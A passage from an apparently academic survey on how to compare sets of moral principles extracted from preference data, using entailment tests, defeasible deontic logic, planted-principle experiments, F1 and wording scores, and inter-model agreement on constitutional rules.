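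The low score without "must" is as much of a problem for comparing principles as the high score with it. One extraction run may write "You must keep your promises" and another "A decent person keeps promises." A model that recognises obligations mainly by their keywords may treat the second as a description and deny that it entails the first. Park and colleagues found that solved examples with explanations reduced the bias. A simpler precaution for principle sets is to rewrite both in one fixed form, such as "It is wrong to …", before asking about entailment. The rewriter has to decide how strong each original was, and should record those decisions.

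### Principles that tolerate exceptions

Suppose a third extraction run returns only "Lying is wrong." Many people who would say this also think that the lie about the pills is fine. They mean the sentence as a default, just as people say "birds fly" while knowing that penguins don't. Ordinary entailment doesn't work for such sentences, because in classical logic extra information can never undo a conclusion. If "lying is wrong" and "this is a lie" entail "this is wrong", they still entail it after someone adds that the lie will save a life. A person who withdraws the conclusion after learning this was using a defeasible rule, one that holds unless something defeats it.

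The three labels then become hard to apply. If "Lying is wrong" is read as a strict rule, it contradicts P, because it condemns the lie about the pills. If it is read as a default, it could be short for either P or Q. A default also doesn't guarantee that any particular lie is wrong, so a judge who follows the definitions exactly would have to answer "neutral" almost every time.

The results of Brackin's search for contradictions in privacy policies depended on whether qualifications and exceptions counted as contradictions. A policy may promise not to share personal data and elsewhere describe sharing it with the user's consent. Some readers will call this a contradiction and others an ordinary exception. An early version of the search found 30 pairs of statements that the final version left out. All 30 failed only a filter, added later, that discards pairs involving qualifications or standard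 exceptions such as consent.

Two defaults can still be compared by the conclusions they support. They agree if they support the same conclusion for every description of the facts, including those that add an unusual circumstance. People can check this by hand, but slowly. A program can do it if they first translate both sets into a suitable logic.

### Translating both sets into logic

Defeasible deontic logic, which legal researchers use to represent regulations, can express such defaults. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe its rules. Each has a label, a list of conditions and one conclusion, which may carry a mark for obligation [O], prohibition [F] or permission [P]. A separate relation determines which rule wins when two conflict. P could become

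r1: falsehood(X) ⇒ [F] assert(X)

r2: falsehood(X), preventsSeriousHarm(X) ⇒ [P] assert(X)

r2 > r1

To reach a conclusion, the program needs a rule whose conditions hold. It must then show, for every rule with the opposite conclusion, either that the rule's conditions fail or that a superior rule defeats it. Both rules apply to the lie about the pills, and r2 defeats r1. Only r1 applies to the lie about the refund.

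Q has the same form, with wouldAccept(X) in place of preventsSeriousHarm(X). A falsehood either has or lacks each of these two features, which gives four combinations. The program tries all four and finds that P and Q differ on the two where exactly one feature is present. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. In the formal language, then, a program can test every describable case, which nobody can do for ordinary sentences.

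For principles without exceptions, the comparison is even simpler. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) translates a premise and a claim into logic and runs two checks. The premise entails the claim if it is inconsistent with the claim's negation, and contradicts the claim if it is inconsistent with the claim itself. If it is inconsistent with both, the premise probably contradicts itself. A random sample of 1,000 pairs of everyday sentences contained no such premise. A list of strict moral principles is much more likely to contradict itself. For example, "Do not lie" and "Protect people from serious harm" contradict each other once the facts of the pills case are added.

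The translation itself introduces errors. If a model writes P with the condition preventsSeriousHarm and P* with preventsBadInjury, the program treats these as separate features and reports that P and P* disagree. Comparing the principles therefore still requires judging whether the two names mean the same thing. Horner and colleagues found this problem when they had models translate parts of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies. For one condition that the experts always called resolvable15Days, the models invented several names, including resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. Giving the models a list of earlier names made them reuse names more often, but sometimes for conditions the names didn't fit.

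The models always marked obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly but did worse on the conditions. The best set-ups fully reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in the experts' version, although the scoring was harsh because it gave no credit for correctly splitting one rule into several. Horner and colleagues also left out the relation that decides which rule takes precedence when two conflict, because their texts contained few examples of it, though this is the most important part for moral principles with exceptions.

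Experts disagree about translations too. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on about half of the terms and 3 per cent of the rules. After settling on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 85 per cent of the terms but still only 26 to 53 per cent of the rules. If different people translated the two sets of principles, most of the differences a program found between them could come from the translators. The same person should therefore translate both sets using one vocabulary, and do so twice to show how much the result varies.

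A translation that runs without errors can still be wrong. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. Models could answer directly or use the rules and facts to write a program in the logic language Prolog. On tax calculations chosen for their difficulty, the best result was 44.4 per cent, and many of the programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Moral principles should be easier to translate, because tax law is much more complicated than a list of ten principles. A researcher can also check a translation by comparing the program's verdicts on the extraction data with those of a model that applies the original sentences.

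### How far people agree about entailment

These tests all compare models' answers with human labels, but people often disagree about entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 judgments on each of some 500 sentence pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, the judgments formed more than one cluster, as they would if people read the sentences differently, and adding more judges would not remove that kind of disagreement.

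ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) contains 100 human judgments for each of several thousand examples, many of which earlier annotators had disagreed about. The models of the time were nearly perfect on examples where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they didn't. Both studies used general English sentences rather than moral principles.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites evidence from several datasets that annotators agree less about neutral pairs than about entailment or contradiction. Neutral pairs vary, since the hypothesis may add a detail or concern another matter altogether. This lower agreement matters when comparing principle sets, because the important distinction between "equivalent" and "one is stronger" depends on whether the judge answers "entails" or "neutral" in one direction.

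People also sometimes judge that two sentences mean the same without judging that each follows from the other. In the corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64 per cent of the pairs they considered paraphrases, in one direction for 28 per cent, and in neither for 8 per cent. In one pair, one sentence was about getting something and the other about having a higher chance of getting it. Eighty per cent of the annotators accepted the pair as a paraphrase, although most also denied entailment in each direction. A researcher who only asks people whether two principles "mean the same" should expect them to overlook differences of about this size, such as the one between "never risk a life" and "never take a life".

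The disagreement is partly about what it means for one principle to follow from another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that language datasets usually define entailment by what people would ordinarily infer, which it calls "entailment by democracy". By that standard, "Some students managed to pass the exam" may entail that some didn't, although strictly it would still be true if they all passed. "You may lie to protect a friend" similarly suggests that other lies are forbidden. People who count such suggestions as entailments will label many pairs of principles differently from people who don't. The two readings of "unless" in P are an example.

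There seems to be no published study in which people judged whether pairs of moral principles entail each other. The figures from captions, news sentences and contracts may not apply to moral principles. People who care about a moral question might read the principles more carefully, or might see agreement and conflict where they want to.

Until someone runs such a study, a researcher who uses human judges should report how their answers split as well as the majority answer, and include pairs with clear labels, such as P and P* or P and P-minus. The researcher can also ask judges who deny that two principles are equivalent to describe a case on which the principles give different verdicts. Other judges can then check that case, which is usually easier than deciding whether one general sentence follows from another. This method can't support a judgment that the principles are equivalent, because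 no single case can show that.

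## Experiments in which the correct principles are known

When judges disagree about whether two principles mean the same thing, there is no known correct answer to check their judgments against. Some researchers therefore start from a few known statements, build a collection of texts or choices in which those statements hold, and use a method to find statements that explain the collection. Comparing the found statements with the known ones resembles comparing two extraction runs, except that one set is known to be correct. Several of these studies score each pair of statements both by wording and by the cases that each statement picks out, so the two measures can be compared on the same output. Most of the known statements describe what a text is about, and only a few are principles for choosing.

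### Scoring a statement by the texts it picks out

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, planted short descriptions such as "has a topic of sports". Their program looks for a fixed number of descriptions that together explain the patterns in a collection. It finds directions in an embedding space that fit the data, uses a language model to put each direction into words, and then repeatedly replaces the least useful description.

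The main test used five collections already sorted by topic: AG News (4 topics), DBPedia (14), New York Times articles (9), US bills (21) and Wikipedia articles (15). Each topic name served as a planted description, and each test used 2,048 texts. Two other tests used New York Times articles in four languages, with 12 planted descriptions of topic, location and language. One required the program to explain how 20 classes of articles differed, and the other required it to explain how the mix of articles changed over time.

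To score a result, a language model first decides which texts each found description is true of. A matching algorithm then pairs found descriptions with planted ones so that the pairs have as many texts in common as possible. Each pair gets an F1 score:

F1 = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the set of texts that the planted description picks out and B the set that the found one picks out. Suppose the planted description is true of 10 texts in a hundred and the found one is true of 20, including all of those 10. F1 is then 2 · 10/(10 + 20) = 0.67. The found description misses nothing, but it is twice as broad as it should be.

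The separate agreement score for "permissible" uses the same formula. On the 200 invented lies, P and Q therefore have an F1 of 0.67 if we count the lies they permit, and 0.86 if we count the lies they forbid. A researcher comparing moral principles has to choose which verdict to count and report that choice, whereas with topics it is obvious which texts to count.

For the wording score, GPT-4 read the two descriptions without the texts and rated them as similar in meaning (1), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The table gives some of the results for DBPedia.

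| Planted topic | Found topic | Wording rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| film | film | 1 | 0.91 |
| plant | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| book | literary works | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Zhong and colleagues list ten such pairs. GPT-4 rated eight of them as related, but the F1 scores of those eight range from 0.37 to 0.98, so a rating of "related" is very weak evidence that two descriptions apply to the same texts.

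"Related" is a fair rating for "athlete" and "sports", since a stadium has to do with sports but isn't an athlete. But in DBPedia, nearly every text about sports is about an athlete. "Music" applies to 12 per cent of the texts and "artist" to 7 per cent. An F1 of 0.37 therefore implies that only about half of the texts about artists count as about music.

In the "film" row, the planted and found topics are the same word, yet F1 is only 0.91. This is probably because the labels for the planted topic come from DBPedia's own categories, while a model judges which texts the found topic covers. As with repeat agreement, the score for two different statements should be compared with the score from applying one statement twice.

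The description "a specific species of plant or animal" was the best match for both "plant" and "animal". It covers almost exactly the same texts as the two together, but it is twice as broad as either, so it can't score much above 0.67 with either one. R has the same problem with the two principles in P-plus.

The tests with four languages have a related flaw. If an article is not in English, Spanish or French, it must be in German, so three descriptions contain all the information in four. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues had the program find fewer descriptions than they had planted. But the score is still calculated by matching each planted description to a single description the program found, so a run that captured all the information would score below 1.

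### When the two scores rank methods differently

Zhong and colleagues also compared their full program with reduced versions and with direct prompting, in which a model reads some of the texts and writes descriptions.

| Method | F1, AG News | Wording, AG News | F1, all five | Wording, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Program without the replacement step | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
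| Full program | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

On AG News, the program without the replacement step scores 0.29 higher than direct prompting on F1 but slightly lower on the wording rating. AG News has four topics and each figure averages five runs, so each wording score rests on about 20 ratings. Moving one pair from "related" to "irrelevant" changes the score by 0.025, which would be enough to account for the whole difference in wording. It matters more that the wording rating did not rise with F1. Direct prompting produced descriptions that sounded about as close to the planted topics but picked out the wrong texts far more often.

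Reversals are uncommon in these results. Zhong and colleagues tested five methods on five collections, which allows 50 comparisons between two methods on one collection. Five of these are ties on at least one score. In the other 45, the two scores rank the methods in the same order 38 times and in opposite orders seven times, mostly by small margins. Averaging over many pairs is therefore a reasonable way to choose between extraction methods, even with a coarse rating. A researcher with two principle sets has only a few pairs, so cannot rely on such averaging.

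### Near-ideal and random answers

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, used the same two scores with newer judges. They built pairs of collections from summaries of US bills, and the task was to describe how the two collections differ. In one design, the collections cover three topics from social policy and three from government and the economy. Each topic contributes one subtopic to collection A and another to B. For example, A might contain bills on mental health, and B might contain bills on the drug industry. The planted answers are the three differences in social policy, phrased like "is about Health: Mental". In the hardest version, only 240 of the 1,200 bills in A concern social policy.

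Xu and colleagues started from the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It turns each text's embedding into interpretable features, selects the features that best predict which collection a text belongs to, and has a language model describe them. Xu and colleagues changed the selection to compare texts within each topic and give rare topics as much weight as common ones.

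GPT-4.1 rated each matched pair of descriptions five times as the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0), at a setting that lets its answers vary, and the score is the average. A smaller model, Qwen3, decided which unseen bills each description was true of. Its answers matched GPT-4o-mini's on 95.3 per cent of 600 trial questions.

Xu and colleagues also scored two reference points. In the first, which they call the oracle, a language model reads 20 bills taken from exactly the two sides of a true difference, such as mental health bills from A and drug industry bills from B, and describes how the two sides differ. In the second, the random reference, the same model does the same with 20 bills in two arbitrary groups. The table shows averages over ten runs.

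| | Wording, equal shares | F1, equal shares | Wording, hardest version | F1, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Xu and colleagues' selection | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Original selection | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Even the oracle scores only about 0.75 and 0.71, although it was given the right texts and didn't have to search. Its answer is imperfect because 20 bills can't show exactly where an official category ends. A score of 0.7 between two descriptions can therefore be close to the best one could expect. The bottom of the scale is also above zero, because even arbitrary bills suggest topics that earn partial credit.

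The scores are easier to interpret when rescaled so that random answers get 0 and the oracle gets 1, much as kappa rescales raw agreement. In the hardest version, the original selection then scores about 0.1 on wording and 0 on F1, so its raw wording score of 0.39 was hardly better than that of arbitrary groups. Xu and colleagues' selection matches the oracle on wording, with a score of about 1, but scores only 0.67 on F1 because its descriptions still pick out the wrong bills more often. The raw F1 gap of 0.15 is too large to be due to chance across ten runs.

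The rating is generous because it gives half marks for a shared subject. One planted statement was "is about Agriculture: Food Inspection & Safety". The method returned a description of agriculture-related financial assistance and scored 0.5, although a bill on farm subsidies need not mention food safety. The judge's instructions contain seven solved examples about topics, languages and styles. None includes a negation, an exception or a duty, so they give no guidance on comparing P with P-minus. A judge could easily call P "related" to a rival set (Q), an opposite set (P-minus) and a stronger set (P-plus), and give all three 0.5.

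People can make this mistake too. Xu and colleagues ran the two selection methods on real speeches from Congress, where nobody knows the correct answers, and matched the two resulting lists of ten descriptions by hand. They paired "criticizes proposed federal budget cuts" with a description of speeches about the need to limit federal spending. Both are about the budget, but they describe nearly opposite positions.

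### Scoring the parts of a statement separately

A single rating of 0.5 doesn't show which part of a statement is wrong. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), which tests whether models can draw conclusions from tables of data, divides each conclusion into a context, some variables and a relationship. In "for men younger than 20, the popularity of product A rises with age", the context is men younger than 20, the variables include age and popularity, and the relationship is that one rises with the other. GPT-4 splits the found and the correct conclusion into simple claims of this kind and pairs the claims whose contexts it judges equivalent. The score is

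HMS = ctx_F1 × average over paired claims of (var_F1 × rel_acc)

Here ctx_F1 is twice the number of paired contexts divided by the total number of contexts in the two conclusions, and var_F1 is the same measure for variables. The last term, rel_acc, is 1 if the relationships are the same, 0.5 if the found relationship includes the correct one but is broader, and 0 otherwise. The published scores are the result multiplied by 100.

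We can adapt this to principles by treating the condition as the context, the kind of act as the variable and the verdict as the relationship. P then consists of two claims: lying is wrong when it isn't needed to prevent serious harm, and permissible when it is. P-minus has the same two contexts but gives "wrong" in both. With P as the correct answer, P-minus scores 1 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the parts of the score show that the error is in the verdict on the exception. Q scores 0, because neither of its contexts is equivalent to one of P's. That is a harsh score for two principles that agree on 80 per cent of the 200 lies, but it correctly shows that they differ in their conditions.

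The score gives half credit for a broader relationship only when the found answer is the broader one, so swapping the two statements can change the score. Neither of two extraction runs is the answer key, so a researcher comparing them would have to calculate the score both ways.

Scores on this test are low. The best system in 2024 scored about 25 out of 100, even though it received its own scores as feedback between attempts. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) reports 33.7 as the best later result. Here too, guessing can score above zero. Llama-3 got 11.5 by guessing from the question and the tables' descriptions, without opening the tables.

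*Searching for What Matters* (2026) planted 351 claims in large tables about subjects such as health and finance. These claims are closer to rules with exceptions. Some effects begin only at a threshold, some hold for a single group of people, and some reverse direction under a further condition. Two claims count as the same only if their variables, form and conditions all match. The best system recovered 51 per cent of the planted claims, and 47 per cent of the claims it made were correct. In most of its failures, it found a relevant variable but got the form or the condition wrong. If extraction of moral principles fails in the same way, the typical error will be a principle that covers the right kind of act but has the wrong exception, and a rating that gives credit for the kind of act alone will not detect this error.

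### Planted principles in preference data

The tests closest to principle extraction use preferences between chatbot answers. Findeis and colleagues made three small datasets, each from three principles with ten pairs of answers per principle. The first used arbitrary preferences, such as lemon over raspberry ice cream. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices. The researchers scored the extracted lists by reconstruction accuracy and compared the wording only by reading. From that reading, they reported that the lists often corresponded closely to the principles used to build the datasets.

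On the second dataset, reconstruction accuracy is a weak test of the extracted principles, because the model applying them already matched most of the verdicts without any principles. On the other two datasets, the extracted lists clearly improved the model's accuracy, so they must have contained some information about the principles Findeis and colleagues had planted.

Henneking and Beger scored accuracy and wording. They took five principles from the original Constitutional AI work and had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to follow one principle each. This gave them 100 pairs for extraction and 50 for testing. A model then matched the extracted principles with the planted ones and rated their similarity from 1 to 10.

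| Principle set | Choices reproduced | Similarity to planted set |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 92% | 5.0 |
| First revision | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| Planted set itself | not reported | 5.8 |

The planted set got only 5.8 out of 10 when the model compared it with itself. Henneking and Beger suspect that the model matches and rates principles poorly, and that differences in format may have contributed. With 5.8 as the practical maximum, all three extracted sets did fairly well. The first revision leads on accuracy by one percentage point, which is half a test pair, and the second leads on similarity by a total of two points across five ratings, so neither lead means much. Both measures do separate the extracted sets from the unrelated one.

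These planted principles were probably easier to find than real ones, since each rewritten answer displayed a single principle. Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, relabelled existing pairs of answers according to chosen principles, with less success. The method embedded the pairs, clustered them and asked a model for the principle behind each cluster. It didn't recover the planted list, because the clusters reflected the topics of the conversations rather than which answer better fit the principle. Good results with planted topics may therefore not carry over to norms.

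### Right answers from the wrong statement

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, tested how often a system gets the right results without stating the right rule. They used 100 known rules for transforming lists of numbers. In each trial, a model saw some examples, wrote 64 candidate rules, condensed them to eight, and turned those into programs. A judge model found a correct rule among the 64 in 46.4 per cent of trials, but the final program gave the right output for a new list in 62 per cent.

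When the 64 candidates and the eight summaries both included a correct rule, the program succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time. When neither did, it still succeeded 37 per cent of the time, partly because the system could repair a failing program without changing the stated rule and because one new list is a weak test. The asymmetry is still expected, since entailment guarantees equal verdicts but equal verdicts can occur without it.

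F1 can also be high for a wrong answer when two properties occur together. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 300 problems designed around such pairs of properties. In a typical problem, a system has to say how two collections differ in topic. Collection A is mostly about sports and B mostly about art, but every text in A is also in English and every text in B in French. If all of A is about sports and none of B is, "is in English" and "is sports-related" pick out the same texts, so the F1 between them is 1. If only 60 per cent of A is about sports, F1 is still 0.75, which is higher than "literary works" got as a match for "book". The study catches this error, which F1 can't, by rating the wording and counting an answer as correct only if a language model judges it equivalent in meaning to the planted one.

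P and Q would have the same problem. Suppose a researcher plants P by labelling a collection of lies according to it, and an extraction run returns Q. If the lies in the collection that prevent serious harm are exactly the ones that the deceived person would accept, Q gets an F1 of 1 on the lies it permits, compared with 0.67 on the 200 invented lies. The score depends on the collection of cases as well as the two principles, so it can't show by itself that one principle has recovered the other.

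*Searching for What Matters* deals with this by intervention. The evaluator changes the variable named in a claim and uses the hidden model that generated the data to recalculate the outcome. A variable that merely accompanies the real cause has no effect. For verdicts, the evaluator can similarly rewrite a case so that only one feature changes. For example, the suicidal friend could become someone who would never accept being lied to, even to stay alive. P would still permit the lie about the pills, but Q would now forbid it.

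None of these studies planted a ban with an exception, like P, so nobody knows how well either score would work on one. F1 would probably be noisier than it is for topics, because deciding whether a lie was needed to prevent serious harm is harder than deciding whether a text is about sports. A researcher who planted P could at least label every rewritten case by applying P. If the original verdicts came from people, the researcher has to go back and ask those people to judge the rewritten cases.

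## Repeated extraction from real preference data

When the verdicts come from real people, nobody knows which principles are correct, so a researcher can only compare extraction runs with one another. Clifford and colleagues ran the extraction procedure with six language models on three collections of preferences between chatbot answers. AlpacaEval covers how well answers follow instructions, Chatbot Arena contains choices by members of the public, and PRISM contains choices from conversations, some about social and ethical questions. PRISM is the closest of the three to moral verdicts, although it also includes conversations about recipes and cleaning.

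In each of its runs, a model wrote 400 candidate principles, clustering reduced these to 100, and the same model voted on the pairs of answers with each remaining principle. A program then built a list of 30 by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs, and the same model judged held-out pairs using the list. PRISM and Chatbot Arena each had 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs, and AlpacaEval had 520 and 128.

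### Two lists with the same accuracy

On PRISM, the list from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat reproduced 65.7 per cent of the held-out choices and the list from GPT-4o-mini 66.0 per cent, a difference of about one test pair. The table shows four principles from each list, all beginning "Select the response that".

| DeepSeek v3.1 Chat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| focuses on interpersonal relationships context | invites further elaboration on topics |
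| expresses understanding of the user's concern | includes practical cashflow management advice |
| fully embodies the character's traits | avoids mentioning previous recipe failures |
| provides more detailed meal descriptions | provides more detailed cleaning steps |

Clifford and colleagues describe DeepSeek's principles as mostly about relationships and storytelling, and GPT-4o-mini's as mostly about managing the conversation and giving practical advice. They conclude that accuracy doesn't single out one explanation of the data. They reached this view by reading the lists, and they report no wording score, entailment test or count of how often the two lists lead to the same choice. They also picked this pair because its accuracies were so close, so it illustrates that similarly accurate lists can differ but doesn't show how often they do.

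The two lists differ in wording, but they may not disagree. None of the eight principles in the table contradicts another. An answer can, for example, both express understanding and give cashflow advice. Most of the principles are also narrow. The median DeepSeek principle applied to 2.3 per cent of the training pairs, and the median GPT-4o-mini principle applied to 6.7 per cent. Lists like these may differ because they cover different cases, as P and P-plus do, and not in the way P and Q do. Principles on different topics may also share a preference. In the last row, one principle is about meals and the other is about cleaning, but both favour the more detailed answer.

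By the earlier arithmetic for two-way verdicts, two lists with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 31.7 to 99.7 per cent of the test pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 55 per cent. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) names two of the possibilities. Predictive multiplicity means equally accurate models give different predictions, and decision-basis multiplicity means they give the same prediction on different grounds. The published figures are compatible with a large amount of either.

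The match in accuracy also depends on how the votes combine.

| Combining rule | DeepSeek's list | GPT-4o-mini's list |
|---|---|---|
| Model's overall judgment | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| Fixed order of priority | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Decision tree | 64.0% | 52.2% |

With 400 test pairs, the gap under majority vote could be due to chance, but the gap of almost 12 points under the decision tree is too large to be. GPT-4o-mini's overall judgment seems to use something that its votes on the separate principles don't capture. Each model also read only its own list, so the two matching scores come from different models as well as different principles.

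### Same candidates, different lists

Choosing principles differently from the same candidates, with the same model, changes the text but hardly changes the accuracy. Clifford and colleagues compared their selection method with the original procedure, which ranks principles by correct minus incorrect votes. In an example from AlpacaEval, five of the original procedure's ten top-ranked principles favored specific details or concrete examples, in slightly different words. The selection by Clifford and colleagues' method was more varied and also covered numerical constraints, formatting and metaphors. Averaged over models and datasets, the two methods' held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points under each of the three combining rules they used.

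One-to-one matching would give such a pair of lists a low wording score, because several near-copies in one list would have only one or two principles to match in the other, and the rest would go unmatched. The low score would partly reflect repetition rather than disagreement. But repetition does affect a majority vote, since five versions of one principle get five votes.

### Refining the principles

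Clifford and colleagues also developed a refined extraction method, ICAI+, which tests each candidate principle early and rewrites the mediocre ones. The model applies a new principle to a sample of up to 100 labelled pairs, one pair at a time. In most runs, the program discards the principle if, after 50 pairs, it has applied to fewer than 2 per cent of them, or if it has produced more than four votes and fewer than 55 per cent were correct. If the accuracy is between 55 and 65 per cent, the model sees some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong, and writes a more precise version, which goes through the same test. This continues until 50 principles have survived.

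The rewriting step tends to add exceptions. In the AlpacaEval example, six of the first ten refined principles contain "unless", "except" or "only when", while none of the first ten original principles does. One refined principle favours answers that follow numerical constraints "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements". Moral principles need exceptions too, but when a model sees only a handful of failures, several different exceptions may fit them. P and Q result from choosing between such exceptions. Refinement could therefore make two runs more likely to return rivals, but the published results don't test this.

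The next table shows results averaged over the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The last two columns show how often each combining rule picks the same answer as the model's overall judgment, with the list of principles held fixed.

| Combining rule | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with overall judgment, original | Agreement with overall judgment, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
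| Overall judgment | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Fixed order of priority | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The accuracies are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way and the agreement figures by 4 to 6. Refinement hardly improves the accuracy of the overall judgment, but it brings majority vote up to almost the same level. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a model giving an overall judgment can use its own preferences to make up for vague or missing principles, which a vote count can't do.

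Much of the disagreement between combining rules probably arises because many principles don't apply to a given pair. The original principles applied to about 14 per cent of the training pairs on average, so only about four of the 30 applied to a typical pair. When the votes tie, the majority rule always picks the first answer, which amounts to a guess because the order of the answers carries no information. The model giving an overall judgment can still choose on grounds outside the list. The refined principles applied to about 51 per cent of the pairs, which should make ties less common.

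Overall judgment and majority vote agree on 73.4 per cent of pairs, but with average accuracies of 64.5 and 60.7 per cent, they would agree on 53 per cent even if their mistakes were independent. The error consistency between them is therefore about 0.43, and about 0.53 after refinement. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages.

### One principle read by several models

To find out how much the votes depend on which model applies the principles, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models' runs and had every model vote using all 60. They did this separately for original and refined principles. For the repeat figures, the same model applied the same principles again.

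| | Same model, repeated | Two models, original | Two models, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on whether the principle applies | 87.0% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Agree on which answer it favours, where both apply it | 80.5% | 72.2% | 73.0% |

(The 73 per cent agreement between models given in the paper's abstract is for refined principles.) Applying the noise correction from the section on probe cases to a repeat agreement of 0.805 and an agreement between models of 0.722 suggests that two models really read a principle differently on about 14 per cent of the pairs where both apply it. The rest of the disagreement is noise. Some of it may come from the instructions, which tell the model to be decisive and pick a side even when it is uncertain.

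Agreement varied widely between pairs of models. On the original principles, GPT-4o and DeepSeek favoured the same answer 79.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as one model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o-mini did so 65.4 per cent of the time. The stronger models agreed more with each other, so current models may do better than the averages. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the two models in the matched pair, agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of their votes would have differed even if they had extracted exactly the same list.

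Refinement seems to make models agree slightly less about whether a principle applies, and Clifford and colleagues attribute most of the drop to GPT-5.4-nano. But chance agreement also fell. Two models that each applied a principle to a random 14 per cent of pairs would agree on 76 per cent of them, because they would usually both leave it out. At 51 per cent, they would agree on about half. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.29 for the original principles and 0.62 for the refined ones. The correction is rough because some principles apply far more often than others, and the sampled principles may not be typical. Still, refinement probably made it clearer when a principle applies.

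To separate the effects of the lists, the models and noise, a researcher can have both models read both lists twice under the same combining rule. Suppose DeepSeek gives the same verdict under both lists on 85 per cent of pairs, and agrees with itself on 86 per cent when it rereads one list. Then any larger disagreement between the two original runs comes mainly from the models. If DeepSeek's agreement between the lists is instead 70 per cent, the lists differ, at least as DeepSeek reads them.

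For the 400 PRISM test pairs, this would take 3,200 model calls. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the roughly 350,000 calls behind their results cost $250, so at the same average price the comparison would cost between two and three dollars.

### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

He and colleagues studied disagreement between readers in more detail, using rules that already exist instead of extracted ones. They rephrased 56 principles from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models then judged whether chatbot answers from WildChat complied with each rule. The models had to answer yes or no. Disagreement on one scenario is the Shannon entropy of the answers:

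H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer yes, and a term with a share of zero counts as zero. With five models, H is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. The score for a rule is the average over all scenarios. With only two readers, H is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, so the average is simply the share of cases on which they disagree. Entropy therefore extends verdict agreement to a whole panel, or to more than two principle sets, but like raw agreement it makes no correction for chance.

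In a first test on 1,000 scenarios, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the 56 rules. The models disagreed most about the rule requiring an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. On that rule, they were unanimous in only 6 per cent of scenarios, and the average entropy was 0.81. These figures imply that the models split three to two in about half of the scenarios and that two models picked at random agreed about 52 per cent of the time.

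The rule is fairly clear, but the models probably disagreed because most everyday chats have nothing to do with equality and they had no option to mark the rule as not applicable. One model may count a recipe as compliant because it does nothing wrong, while another may count it as a violation because it recognises no rights. In that case, much of the measured disagreement is about how to label chats that the rule doesn't cover.

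### Fixing how models read a rule

He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They adapted 12 methods from the principles that American judges use to read statutes. A narrow reading, for example, follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad reading follows the purpose of the rule even where this departs from the text. They used 5,000 scenarios to test the five rules with the most disagreement. The table gives the average entropy.

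| The answer must … | No method | Best of 12 methods | Worst of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| indicate a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

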